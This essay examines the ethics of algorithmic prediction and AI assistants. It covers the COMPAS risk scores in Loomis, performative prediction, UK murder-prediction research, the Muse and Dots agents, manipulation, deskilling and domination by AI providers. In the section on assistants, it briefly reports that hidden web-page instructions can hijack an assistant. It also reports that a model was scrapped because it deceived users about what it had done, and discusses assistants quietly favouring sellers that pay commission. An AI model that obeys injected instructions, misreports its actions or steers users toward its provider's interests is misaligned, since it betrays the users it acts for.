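The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) describes how prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The judge told him that his COMPAS score identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". Citing the score, his record and the seriousness of the crime, the judge refused probation and sentenced him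 to six years in prison, followed by five under supervision.

COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate three risks from one to ten: reoffending before trial, reoffending in general, and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The scores depend mostly on criminal history, such as his 12 previous arrests, and to a lesser extent on factors such as drug use and criminal friends. They show how people with similar histories tend to behave, not how likely a particular defendant is to reoffend. A young, unemployed man with an early first arrest and a history of breaking supervision rules can score high for violence even if he has never been violent.

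Loomis argued that the score denied him due process, the constitutional right to fair legal procedures. He said he could not check its accuracy because Northpointe, the company that makes COMPAS, treats the formula as a trade secret. He also argued that using the score meant judging him by other people's behaviour instead of as an individual, and that the score was based partly on his sex.

The court rejected all three arguments. Loomis could check the 21 answers about his record that came with the score, and could argue that other facts showed the score was wrong. The judge had also considered those other facts. Men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored sex would misjudge both. But the court ruled that judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that it may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can safely stay in the community.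 Reports must also warn judges that the formula is secret and that the score may be racially biased.

These limits are hard to apply. The judge had mentioned the score while ruling out probation, but the court accepted his later statement that he would have passed the same sentence without it. There is little reason to show judges a score that never changes a sentence, but when a score does have an effect, it is hard to tell whether it was the deciding factor. Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained that the court did not understand how COMPAS worked and had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief about it.

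Two months before the ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, 44.9% of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Northpointe replied that the scores were about equally reliable for both groups, since roughly six in ten people with medium or high scores reoffended in each. Both claims were correct. The recorded reoffending rate was higher among Black defendants, and Chouldechova's identity implies that when these rates differ, an imperfect score that is equally reliable for both groups cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates.

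A perfectly accurate score would end that dispute. It would also remove much of the basis for Loomis's complaint, because it would be right about him as an individual and contain no errors for him to find.

### Can a prediction that jails people come true?

It is unclear what a perfect risk score would be, because judges use the scores to decide whom to lock up, and locking people up changes what they do. Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic app that predicts a road will be clear, which leads drivers to take that road and fill it.

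In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, worked out when a public prediction can come true even if publishing it changes the outcome. Let R(p) be the outcome that follows from publishing the prediction p, with both between 0 and 1. The prediction is correct if R(p) = p. If R has no sudden jumps, at least one correct prediction exists, because a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side must meet the diagonal.

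When a court uses a prediction to choose between jail and release, sometimes no prediction can be correct. Suppose 1 means that a man commits a crime in the next year and 0 means that he does not, and the court detains everyone whose prediction is 1. Let R(p) be the outcome after prediction p. If he would offend when free but not in jail, then R(0) = 1 and R(1) = 0, so both predictions are wrong. A system whose predictions had to match what actually happened would therefore fail for every such defendant, however much information it had.

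A different problem arises if the court detains people at random, each with a probability equal to their score, p. A man who would certainly offend if released then offends with probability 1 − p, which equals p only when p is 0.5. If the system gave every such man a score of 0.5, half would go free and offend, as predicted, even though all were certain to offend if released. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a system allowed to randomise can always find predictions that match outcomes on average, even if R has jumps, but also shows that such predictions can explain none of the differences between people.

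A prediction can also help make itself true. A score for reoffending after prison predicts what someone will do once released, so imprisoning him only delays the point at which the prediction can be checked. The American Bar Association has warned that placing low-risk offenders with higher-risk ones may make them more likely to reoffend. If a court imprisons a harmless man because of a wrong score and he comes out dangerous, his next arrest will seem to confirm the score. When a model looks accurate on data that its own predictions helped produce, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare it to an echo chamber.

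To avoid these problems, we can define a perfect score as one that always correctly predicts what a person would do if released, whether or not the court releases him. Nobody could check this for people in jail, but the definition is coherent. It still doesn't specify the kind of release, as this example of three defendants who might miss a court date shows.

| Defendant | Released without help | Released with reminders | Detained |
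|---|---|---|---|
| Plans to flee | Misses court | Misses court | Attends |
| Forgets appointments | Misses court | Attends | Attends |
| Reliable | Attends | Attends | Attends |

A perfect prediction of what happens without help gives the first two defendants the same score. A judge who saw only the score might jail both, although a text message would be enough for one of them.

### Seven objections to predicting individuals

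*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) makes seven objections to systems that base decisions on machine-learning predictions of what individuals will do. It finds at least partial evidence for every objection in each of the eight systems it examines, including the COMPAS tool for pretrial decisions.

| Objection | Evidence from COMPAS | Would perfect accuracy answer it? |
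|---|---|---|
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | People with little or no legal expertise did as well | Yes |
| The training data differ from the people the system later judges | Some of the data date from 2004–05 | Yes |
| Performance differs between groups | More false alarms for Black defendants | Yes, for errors |
| People game the measure | Defendants can fake their answers to questions such as whether a hungry person has a right to steal | Yes |
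| The system predicts the wrong thing | It predicts arrests instead of crimes | Only in part |
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Reminders can reduce missed court dates without detention | No |
| People cannot contest the result | Defendants cannot inspect the model | Only in part |

Wang and colleagues set out to show that the systems fail by their developers' own standards of accuracy, fairness and efficiency, which is why accuracy answers so many of these objections. They accept that an idealised version would have most of the advantages its supporters claim. For example, a defendant could not game a perfect score, because the only way to lower it would be to become less likely to offend.

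If arrest records captured every crime and nothing else, COMPAS would predict reoffending rather than rearrest. But sentencing has several aims, including deterrence, rehabilitation and retribution, and the risk of reoffending is directly relevant only to some of them. Wang and colleagues argue that prediction suits incapacitation, which means detaining people so they cannot commit further crimes, better than rehabilitation. A court with a perfect risk score might therefore neglect rehabilitation because it had no equally precise number for that aim.

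Even a perfectly accurate and fair risk score would not be enough to choose a sentence, because it predicts what happens under one kind of release and does not compare the alternatives. A different system could make that comparison if it correctly predicted the results of every possible sentence, treatment and form of supervision, but that is a much harder task. Somebody would still have to decide how many months in jail are justified to prevent one theft.

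Even if there were no mistakes to correct, a defendant might want to argue that the court should not use the score for this purpose, or that "high risk" should begin at eight instead of six. Wang and colleagues point out that public agencies that buy such systems in effect hand some of these policy decisions to the developer. The developer here, Northpointe, is a private company, so defendants cannot vote it out.

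### Jail for a crime that never happens

Suppose two men commit a burglary together and are equally to blame, and a perfect risk score predicts that only one will burgle again. If the judge gives that man four years and his partner two, he spends the extra two years in prison for something he has not done. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin quotes scholars who say that offenders should not get "more time than they morally deserve" because of their risk.

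This principle may still allow some difference between the two men. The criminologist Norval Morris argued that blame sets only a range of fair sentences, within which judges can pursue other aims. If anything from two to four years is fair for the burglary, neither man gets more than he deserves, though the one serving four years can fairly complain that he is serving twice as long for the same act. This argument does not apply before trial, because the law presumes the defendant is innocent.

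The philosopher Christopher New argued in 1992 that it might be fair to fine a driver before he speeds, if the police were certain he would speed and could not reach him afterwards. Saul Smilansky replied that this fails to respect the driver, who is still innocent and could still decide not to speed. Preventive jail is harder to justify than New's fine, because New's driver does go on to break the law. A man whose detention prevents his crime never commits it, so he never deserves to be punished for it.

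Defenders of preventive jail can argue that, like quarantine, it is not a punishment. Health officials may quarantine a traveller with a dangerous infection even though she has done nothing wrong, and a man who is certain to kill someone is at least as dangerous. The comparison is persuasive for threats that serious. But quarantine implies no blame, should last no longer than the danger, and should be as comfortable as officials can reasonably make it. A longer prison sentence usually meets none of these conditions. It is also unnecessary if a perfect system shows that weekly visits from a probation officer would prevent the crime.

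The EU's AI Act reflects part of this objection by banning systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The reason, given in Recital 42, is that people should be judged on their actual behaviour. That reason would apply even if the predictions were correct. COMPAS would probably fall outside the ban because it relies heavily on criminal records.

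### Explanations people can use

Loomis received bar charts of his risk scores and a list of answers about his past, but he might have needed more than that even if the scores had been perfectly accurate and fair.

Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people need to be able to stand up for their own interests in institutions they cannot easily leave. They have to know the institution's rules to plan ahead and make their case. They also have to know how officials reached a decision before they can hold anyone responsible for it. Vredenburgh makes a similar argument about workplaces that workers cannot understand.

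To show what planning would be like without such rules, Wang and colleagues describe a fictional state, West Dakota, that replaces its minimum driving age with a model that predicts accidents. Parents can no longer plan when to buy a car because nobody knows when a teenager will qualify, and making the model perfect would not help them. Someone on probation would have the same problem if he knew that a court might jail him for a high score but didn't know what would raise it.

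The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that people who govern owe explanations to the whole political community, as well as to the person affected. Citizens have to be able to tell whether officials are using their power legitimately and have the authority to use it. If a perfect system were secret, citizens could be sure that everyone it jailed would otherwise have offended, but they would not know who chose which crimes to look for, or whether officials had checked bankers for fraud as thoroughly as teenagers for theft.

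Judges are not transparent either, since the reasons they give may not be their real ones, but a lawyer can challenge those reasons on appeal. This is why Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to explain on the record how relevant a risk score was and what its weaknesses were. *What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022) goes further and argues that advice to a decision-maker is legitimate only if someone has looked for arguments against it. It judges COMPAS illegitimate because relevant criticisms of the tool stay hidden.

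Perfect accuracy might make useful explanations harder to give. Crimes sometimes depend on chance, so the true explanation of a defendant's risk score might be that he will run into an old accomplice at a bus stop next March. If the court told him this, he could avoid the bus stop. An explanation is most useful to him when it lets him prove the prediction wrong, so an agency that cared only about its record of correct predictions would have a reason to withhold it.

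### Judges also predict

A judge who sets bail without a risk score still has to guess whether the defendant will return to court, usually in a few minutes and with little feedback. Wang and colleagues report that the US detains more than 400,000 people before trial. Many of them are presumably in jail because a judge guessed wrong, which matters far more to them than whether a risk score's formula is secret.

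In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues tested how much judges' release decisions could improve with better prediction. They trained a model on New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013. Judges there were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the researchers mainly measured "crime" as failure to appear. Judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and 56% of those released failed to appear.

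The researchers could not observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. But cases were assigned roughly at random, and some judges were much more lenient than others, so the researchers could take the defendants lenient judges had released and check which of them the model would have jailed to match stricter judges' jailing rate. In their simulation, following the model could cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Half that reduction nationwide would keep more than 80,000 people out of jail at any one time.

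Results from real courts have been much weaker. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that after Kentucky required judges to consider risk scores in 2011, releases rose only slightly, missed court dates increased, and judges soon returned to their old habits. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) found that showing a judge the score had little overall effect on decisions or on defendants' later behaviour.

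One explanation is that judges overrule good advice. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied a court where judges could depart from an algorithm's recommendation. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they departed from it, while the other 10% did better.

But judges sometimes overrule a score because they have other aims. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia, which introduced risk scores in sentencing in the early 2000s. Defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores received shorter ones, but the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Part of the reason was that judges were more lenient with young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend but whom courts have long considered less blameworthy. A perfect score would have given these judges stronger evidence that young defendants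 were dangerous, but no reason to consider them more blameworthy.

The simulation is still a good reason not to treat judges' intuition as a safe alternative. Courts could get some of the simulated benefits by using scores only to release people, never counting a high score against a defendant. This rule would avoid jailing anyone because of a prediction, though it would also release some people whom there was good reason to jail. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin already lists diverting low-risk offenders from prison as a proper use of risk scores.

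### Predicting murder in Britain

England and Wales have used a tool called OASys since 2001. The civil liberties group Statewatch reports in *UK: Over 1,300 people profiled daily* that prison and probation staff completed 9,420 assessments in one week of January 2025. The scores inform decisions about bail, sentencing and the type of prison someone is sent to. An official evaluation found them less accurate for Black and mixed-race offenders than for white ones. Prisoners told Statewatch that their files contained the wrong offences and that they could rarely get these errors corrected. At the time, the government planned to replace OASys nationally in 2026.

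Sobanan Narenthiran, a former prisoner, told Statewatch that other prisoners had warned him not to be too honest in the assessment, because talking freely about problems in his life could reduce his chances of parole. A perfect tool would have no wrong offences in its files, but it would count a drug problem against him whether or not he had told anybody about it.

In April 2025, Desmarais (2025) and other journalists reported that the government had been studying how to predict who would commit murder. The Ministry of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2023), a reply to questions about this Homicide Prediction Project, describes it as a pilot for research only. The ministry said it would not use the results to make decisions about individuals and had no plans to give them to the police. Everyone in the study had at least one conviction from before 2015. The ministry expected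 the work to end in December 2024. In October 2024, it confirmed that it had not reviewed the project internally (Ministry of Justice, *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*, 2024).

Statewatch's *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system* reports that Greater Manchester Police shared data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including victims, witnesses and missing people, and that project documents mention "future operationalisation". The ministry said it had obtained police data only about the convicted people in the study. Both accounts could be partly right, since people with convictions also appear in police files as victims and witnesses, but that would not explain plans for future use in a project that was supposedly only research.

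Murder is so rare that even a very good tool would mostly flag the wrong people. Suppose 100 people in a group of 300,000 will kill someone. A tool that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags only 1% of the others would flag 3,089 people, of whom about 3% would be future killers. A perfect tool would flag only the 100. If officials offered those 100 people treatment, or warned and protected their future victims, it would be hard to object to the predictions themselves.

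The other 299,900 people would still have had their records searched. According to Statewatch, the ministry expected data on mental health, addiction, self-harm and disability to be especially useful for prediction. A woman who tells a police officer that she has harmed herself is asking for help, and she might say nothing if she knew the government would use it to predict whether she would kill someone. A perfect tool would correctly predict that she would not, but it would still have used what she told the officer.

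## Personal assistants that act for their users

Millions of people have chosen to let an AI system read their email and act in their name, whereas people do not choose to have the government predict whether they will kill someone. The best-known personal assistants of late 2026 are OpenAI's Dots, which are part of the chatbot ChatGPT, and Meta's Muse. Both are agents, meaning they carry out tasks as well as answer questions, and they keep working after the user closes the app.

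### What the assistants do and see

According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse can send emails, book travel, fill out forms and negotiate on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. The Dot checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) describes a test in which the journalist Casey Newton's Dot turned down a radio show because it clashed with his schedule, and found his lease to help fill in an insurance broker's form.

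An assistant can't spot a refund on a television unless it knows what the user bought. SiliconANGLE reports that Muse needs to connect to people's email, calendar, finance, health and smart home apps. Muse also stores details that a user mentions only once, including friends' dietary restrictions, so it holds information about people who never signed up. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* says that these services become more useful as they get more and better data. Improving them is therefore unlikely to reduce how much data they collect.

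Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half. Muse is free for most purposes. Dots probably have fewer users, because OpenAI at first offered them only with a $100-a-month subscription. It extended them to its $20 plan on 2 December (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

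Both companies make their assistants ask permission for important steps. Muse asks the user before it sends an email or buys something. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), OpenAI designed Dots to ask before a payment or booking, and users must change passwords and transfer money themselves. But once a user approves a login, the Dot stays signed in to that website until the session expires.

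### An assistant that makes no mistakes

Today's assistants make mistakes. Hidden instructions in a web page can make a Dot do something its user never asked for, and OpenAI admits that its defences reduce this risk but don't eliminate it. In September the company scrapped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had done.

A perfectly accurate and fair assistant would do what each user meant, never say anything false, and work equally well for every group. But it would still have to make choices that the user's request leaves open. Suppose a woman asks for a well-reviewed hotel near the station for under €150, five hotels qualify, and she would be equally happy with any of them. The assistant would make no error by picking the one that pays its provider the highest commission.

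Suppose 10 million users make the same kind of request. If the assistant chose at random, each of the five hotel chains would get about 2 million bookings, but if it chose by commission, one chain would get them all. No traveller would be worse off that night, but the other four chains would have to pay the provider or lose the business, and they might raise their prices to cover the cost. Zuckerberg has said that Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions. This would give Meta a reason to make Muse favour sellers who pay more, although it may not do so.

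Personal assistants complicate narrow alignment, which means reliably doing the task the operator set. The user sets the task, but the company decides how the assistant handles whatever the user leaves unspecified, so the assistant can follow the user's instructions perfectly and still serve the company's interests.

### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. Persuasion, by contrast, openly offers people reasons. Coercion leaves people no acceptable alternative, but they know that someone is forcing them, whereas people who have been manipulated think they decided for themselves.

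Manipulation on this definition does not require a false statement. An assistant with access to a man's messages and bank records could work out that he spends more when he is lonely, and suggest a discounted jacket late on Sunday night. The discount might be real and the jacket might suit him. He would probably be annoyed if he knew the reason for the timing, which is a fair sign that the influence depended on his not knowing.

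The definition fits assistants that make suggestions better than those that carry out tasks. The woman who asked for a hotel never weighed the five options, so the assistant did not influence her decision between them. Her complaint would be more like that of a client whose financial adviser took undisclosed commissions. As users delegate more, companies may have less need to manipulate them, because companies can profit from the choices that assistants make for users.

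In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people in the US debate a topic online for several minutes with either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent afterwards were 81% higher than in debates between two people without it. For example, if a human opponent had a 50% chance of moving someone, GPT-4 with the data would have about a 64% chance. Without the data, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than people, and the data did not measurably help human opponents.

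That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% to 161%, and a much larger study found a far smaller effect from using personal data. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, covering 707 political issues. Personalising the conversation increased agreement by only about 0.4 points on average on a 100-point scale. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. The most effective instruction was to give people lots of facts and evidence.

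A model that researchers optimised for persuasion moved opinions by about 16 points on average, but around 30% of its checkable claims were inaccurate. In general, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A perfect assistant could not make false claims, so it might be less persuasive than this model, but it could still choose which of the many true facts to mention.

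Hackenburg's results give good reason to doubt that a company needs an intimate profile of someone to change their mind, but they are weaker evidence about Muse or Dots. The participants talked to the model briefly about politics, knew they were taking part in research, and had not given it years of emails or a link to their bank account. It may also be easier to influence which jacket someone buys than what they think about immigration, since most people care less about the jacket.

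OpenAI and Meta have limited how they use personal data for advertising. ChatGPT chooses adverts on its cheapest plans from the topic of the current conversation, not from past chats or memories, according to *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026). Meta promises that its advertising systems will not receive people's conversations with Muse or the data on the virtual computer where Muse runs. These limits reduce the opportunity for manipulation, but a company that earns commission on sales could have a similar motive to manipulate users even without adverts.

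### Losing skills

Someone who always relies on an assistant may get worse at doing things without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect among 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. They looked only at examinations done without the software, and compared those from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648.

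The doctors may have come to rely on the software and looked less carefully without it, but this was an observational study, and other things changed too. The clinics did far more examinations in the second period, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Even with the software, they found adenomas in only about 25% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. That suggests at least part of the fall came from the workload or the mix of patients. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill acquired over more than 2,000 examinations.

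Better evidence comes from a randomised experiment. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand Turkish high school students, some of whom used GPT-4 while practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse in a later exam that everyone took without AI. Another group used a version that gave hints prepared by teachers instead of answers. They did 127% better in practice and about as well in the exam as students who had practised without AI. The harm therefore depended on the tool's design, and the tool designed to finish tasks quickly led to worse exam results.

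Losing a skill to an assistant that never fails is not always a harm. If software found every adenoma and was always available, patients would have no reason to care how well their doctor could manage without it. Most people who use a calculator don't miss long division. A lost skill matters when the assistant is unavailable, when someone needs the skill to check the assistant's work, or when people value doing the task themselves. A perfect assistant removes most of the need for checking, but it can still become unavailable if the provider raises the price or closes the account. Whether people value doing a task themselves depends on the person and the task. Someone may be glad never to write to an insurer again and still think that a letter to a grieving friend should be in her own words.

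### Losing judgment

People can also let an assistant decide what they believe or value. *Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2026), used AI to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's model. It looked for conversations that might lead people to hold less accurate beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values.

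| Type of distortion | Example | Severe potential | Expected number in 1.5 million conversations | Would an error-free assistant remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a user's suspicion that relatives are plotting against him | About 1 in 1,300 | 1,150 | Mostly |
| Value judgments | A user accepts Claude's verdict that her partner is a bad person | About 1 in 2,100 | 710 | No |
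| Actions | A user sends her partner a message that Claude wrote, without changing a word | About 1 in 6,000 | 250 | No |

Milder cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. These rates measure the potential for harm, because a single conversation rarely shows what the person did afterwards. But some users did come back to say they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted because it didn't sound like them. The classifier may also have made mistakes, and a chatbot that gives advice when asked is different from an agent that makes suggestions unprompted.

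Severe cases were rare, but even a low rate produces many cases when many people use a system every day. More worryingly, users gave higher ratings to conversations with the potential to disempower them than to other conversations. They seem to have liked getting a confident verdict or a message ready to send. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had actually acted against their own values or judgment, but those ratings came after the harm. A company that trained its assistant to please people could therefore make the problem worse without meaning to.

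An assistant that never says anything false would not confirm imaginary plots, which would deal with most of the first category. It is less clear what a correct answer would be when someone asks whether to leave her husband. Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own reasons, and she might never work out hers, even if the assistant had excellent judgment and she would be happier following its advice. Asking a wise friend carries the same risk, but the friend is not available at every hour and will usually get tired of deciding for her.

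### A provider that can change the assistant

Muse and Dots run on computers that their providers control, so the providers can change how an assistant works after a user has come to trust it. A company that makes kettles also has some power over its customers, but it can't alter a kettle after selling it. In November OpenAI began routing Dots' tasks to various models that use less computing power than its best one. Users did not make that decision, though they may well have benefited from it, since OpenAI says newer models give better results on demanding tasks.

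Republicans would object to this power even if the provider always used it well. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, applies their theory to the algorithms behind online advertising and social media. On his account, these algorithms give companies the power to influence how people behave and the power to shape what they think and how they see the world. Users have little power in return because they cannot hold the algorithms or their developers accountable.

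Hamilton gives the example of a man who has to shop for an engagement ring in a private browser window, because adverts for rings would otherwise appear across his devices and spoil the surprise. No company has interfered with him, yet he has changed what he does because of what the adverts might reveal. The example is rather mild, since the man can easily protect himself and most people would sooner call this a nuisance than unfreedom. An advert that someone can ignore is also not interference in Pettit's sense. Hamilton's argument therefore works only if the algorithms can manipulate people or restrict their options, and the persuasion studies suggest that their power to manipulate may be weaker than he assumes.

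The argument is stronger for assistants than for adverts because an assistant's provider can do much more than influence its users. If a woman's assistant manages her bills and appointments, the provider could close her account, refuse to carry out certain tasks, or move a feature she relies on to a more expensive plan. This power might threaten the basic liberties that republican theorists care about most when the assistant handles her correspondence and money, but not when it only chooses her kettle.

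Hamilton also argues that states struggle to control these companies because they operate in many countries and change their products quickly. Britain's response to the new assistants illustrates the problem. According to KBY Technologies' *ICO Says OpenAI Agreed to Voluntary Monitoring of Dots*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, said on 2 December that OpenAI had agreed to voluntary monitoring of Dots. The ICO had described a scheme for Muse in almost the same words a week earlier. Voluntary monitoring may produce useful information sooner than a formal investigation, but a company can presumably leave the scheme, so users' protection still depends on the regulator's legal powers.

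Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, proposes that developers should "design for non-domination". Maas writes mainly about AI in areas such as healthcare and public administration, and distinguishes the "shapers" of a system, who develop and deploy it, from the people it affects. Maas gives three reasons why the shapers dominate those people, none of which depends on the system making mistakes: the shapers make the important decisions, the systems are too opaque for anyone to hold the shapers properly accountable, and wider social structures make their decisions hard to challenge.

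Maas argues that neither more explainable software nor voluntary user participation in design would solve the problem, because the people who shape the system would still have the power to ignore users. Developers also have to consider the surrounding law, politics and economics. Maas therefore looks at ways to give participation "teeth" and at other forms of ownership. For a personal assistant, this might mean letting users refuse an update, or letting an elected users' council veto a change in how the assistant chooses between sellers.

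Letting users veto changes to their assistants could delay urgent security fixes. If a company discovers that websites can trick its assistant into sending them money, it needs to fix the problem for everyone that day, including people who dislike updates. A sensible rule would let providers make urgent security changes immediately but require notice and consent for changes in whom the assistant favours. Someone outside the company would have to check that it wasn't describing changes in whom the assistant favours as security fixes.

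### Choosing to delegate

Defenders of personal assistants can reply that delegation is often an exercise of autonomy. People have long handed work to secretaries, accountants and spouses. A man with a chronic illness who lets an assistant deal with his insurer may have more energy for things he cares about, and it would be odd to say that avoiding paperwork had made him less free.

This is a good answer to most worries about lost skills, provided people know what they are giving up. It also partly answers the worry about power, because users can set terms for their assistants, as the man did when he gave a friend the key to his drinks cabinet. OpenAI lets people set Custom Rules for their Dots, and Meta lets them decide whether Muse may only read their email or also send it. But the comparison holds only while the user's terms bind the company as well as the assistant. If the friend could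 change their agreement whenever she liked, the man would be depending on her goodwill.

Users currently have limited control over what their assistants remember. They can tell Muse to forget specific things, but according to Xcelcor, OpenAI's help pages say that users "currently cannot view, delete, or directly modify individual dot memories". Turning off ChatGPT's memory stops it from sharing memories with the Dot but does not delete what the Dot already has. ChatGPT's new PIN lock for private chats has a similar limit. Tronco (2026) explains in *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* that the lock hides conversations from the user's history and search, which protects them from people such as flatmates, but doesn't change how OpenAI stores them or whether it trains on them.

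The fact that the user chose to delegate is a weaker answer to the loss of judgment. A person can reasonably let an assistant choose her broadband supplier, but if she lets it decide what she values, it is hard to say whether her next decision to delegate is her own or the assistant's.

### Help against more powerful companies

Assistants can also reduce other people's power over their users. Many companies make money because customers don't have time to complain. Suppose an internet provider raises the price by $5 a month for a million customers, and lets anyone who objects keep the old price. If 5% object, the provider earns an extra $57 million a year. If assistants object for 80%, it earns an extra $12 million. The same help could be worth more to a courier who has two weeks' wages at stake and needs to write a convincing appeal after a platform suspends his account.

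This reply is important because the right to contest a decision does little for people who lack the time or confidence to use it. The benefit may shrink as companies get their own assistants to handle complaints. It would also be unequal if wealthier users could pay for a better negotiator, although the assumption of equal service excludes that case.

The reply depends on the assistant's loyalty to its user, which is hardest to maintain when the user's opponent is the assistant's own provider. A user might ask Muse to find the best way to complain about Meta, or to move all her information to a rival. If it helped her just as well with those tasks as with her internet bill, it would give her real power. If it helped less, she would have swapped dependence on many companies for dependence on one. Independent testers could check this by giving an assistant the same complaint against its own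 provider and against other firms.

### Leaving, competition and local control

Users who distrust Meta can switch to OpenAI or to a startup such as Instinct. Competition gives providers a strong reason to keep prices down, protect passwords and avoid obvious disloyalty. If leaving were easy, no provider would have much power to impose bad terms.

Competition works less well against hidden influence, because customers can't punish what they don't notice. The woman with the hotel booking, for example, got a hotel she liked, so she had little reason to suspect her assistant. Competition may even weaken users' judgment, if people give higher ratings to assistants that make up their minds for them and providers compete for those ratings. For competition to reduce hidden influence, outsiders would have to test how assistants choose between sellers and publish the results, so that customers could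 choose loyal assistants.

Leaving also gets harder as an assistant gets better. After two years it may have learned which doctor a user prefers, how she writes to her sister and which bills she disputes, and a new assistant would have to learn all this again. The effort of starting over gives the provider power over her. Portability would reduce that effort by letting her take the information with her. European data protection law already gives people a right to move data they have provided, but regulators generally do not extend it to conclusions that a company has drawn from the data. Those conclusions may be the most valuable part of what a personal assistant has learned, so a useful right to portability would have to include them, in a form that other assistants could read.

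Even with portability, switching protects people only if the alternatives differ in ways they care about. If every assistant earned commissions from sellers, someone who objected to commissions could not avoid them by switching. Providers that charge users directly therefore matter, although a company that charges a subscription can still take commissions.

Local control deals with the provider's power more directly. A user could run an open-weight model, which anybody can download, on her own computer. Nobody could then change it or take it away without her consent. But she would have to maintain it and protect it from attackers, which many people would do worse than Meta does. Meta plans a compromise called Muse Confidential VM, which would encrypt a user's data and conversations with a key that only she holds. This would stop Meta from reading them, but it would not by itself stop Meta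 from changing how Muse behaves.

Whoever trained a local assistant could still have made it favour certain products or opinions before she downloaded it. But her copy would be fixed, so researchers could examine it and the developer could not adjust it in response to her weaknesses. Local control would not preserve her skills, because if she lets the assistant write all her letters, she will get out of practice just as quickly whether it runs on her computer or Meta's.

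## A friendly superintelligence

A user who stops trusting her assistant can delete it and try another. That might be impossible with a superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, said that if computers ever got control, people would survive only as long as the computers allowed it, and with luck might be kept as pets. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said in 2015 that people would want to be the family pet.

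Researchers who worry about superintelligence have mostly tried to work out how to make it benevolent, which they call the Friendly AI problem. If they solved it completely, the AI would want what is good for people, always be right about what that is, and give everyone's interests equal weight. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) compares the decision to build such an AI with the decision to board a plane. People accept a small risk of a crash because the flight will probably go well. But if the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived, they would stay at home whatever the odds.

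### The pets of kind owners

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even the best outcome would be a disaster, because it would make people the slaves of machines. Luck breaks the argument into steps:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. If they should not want anything to dominate them, they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.
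4. So they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

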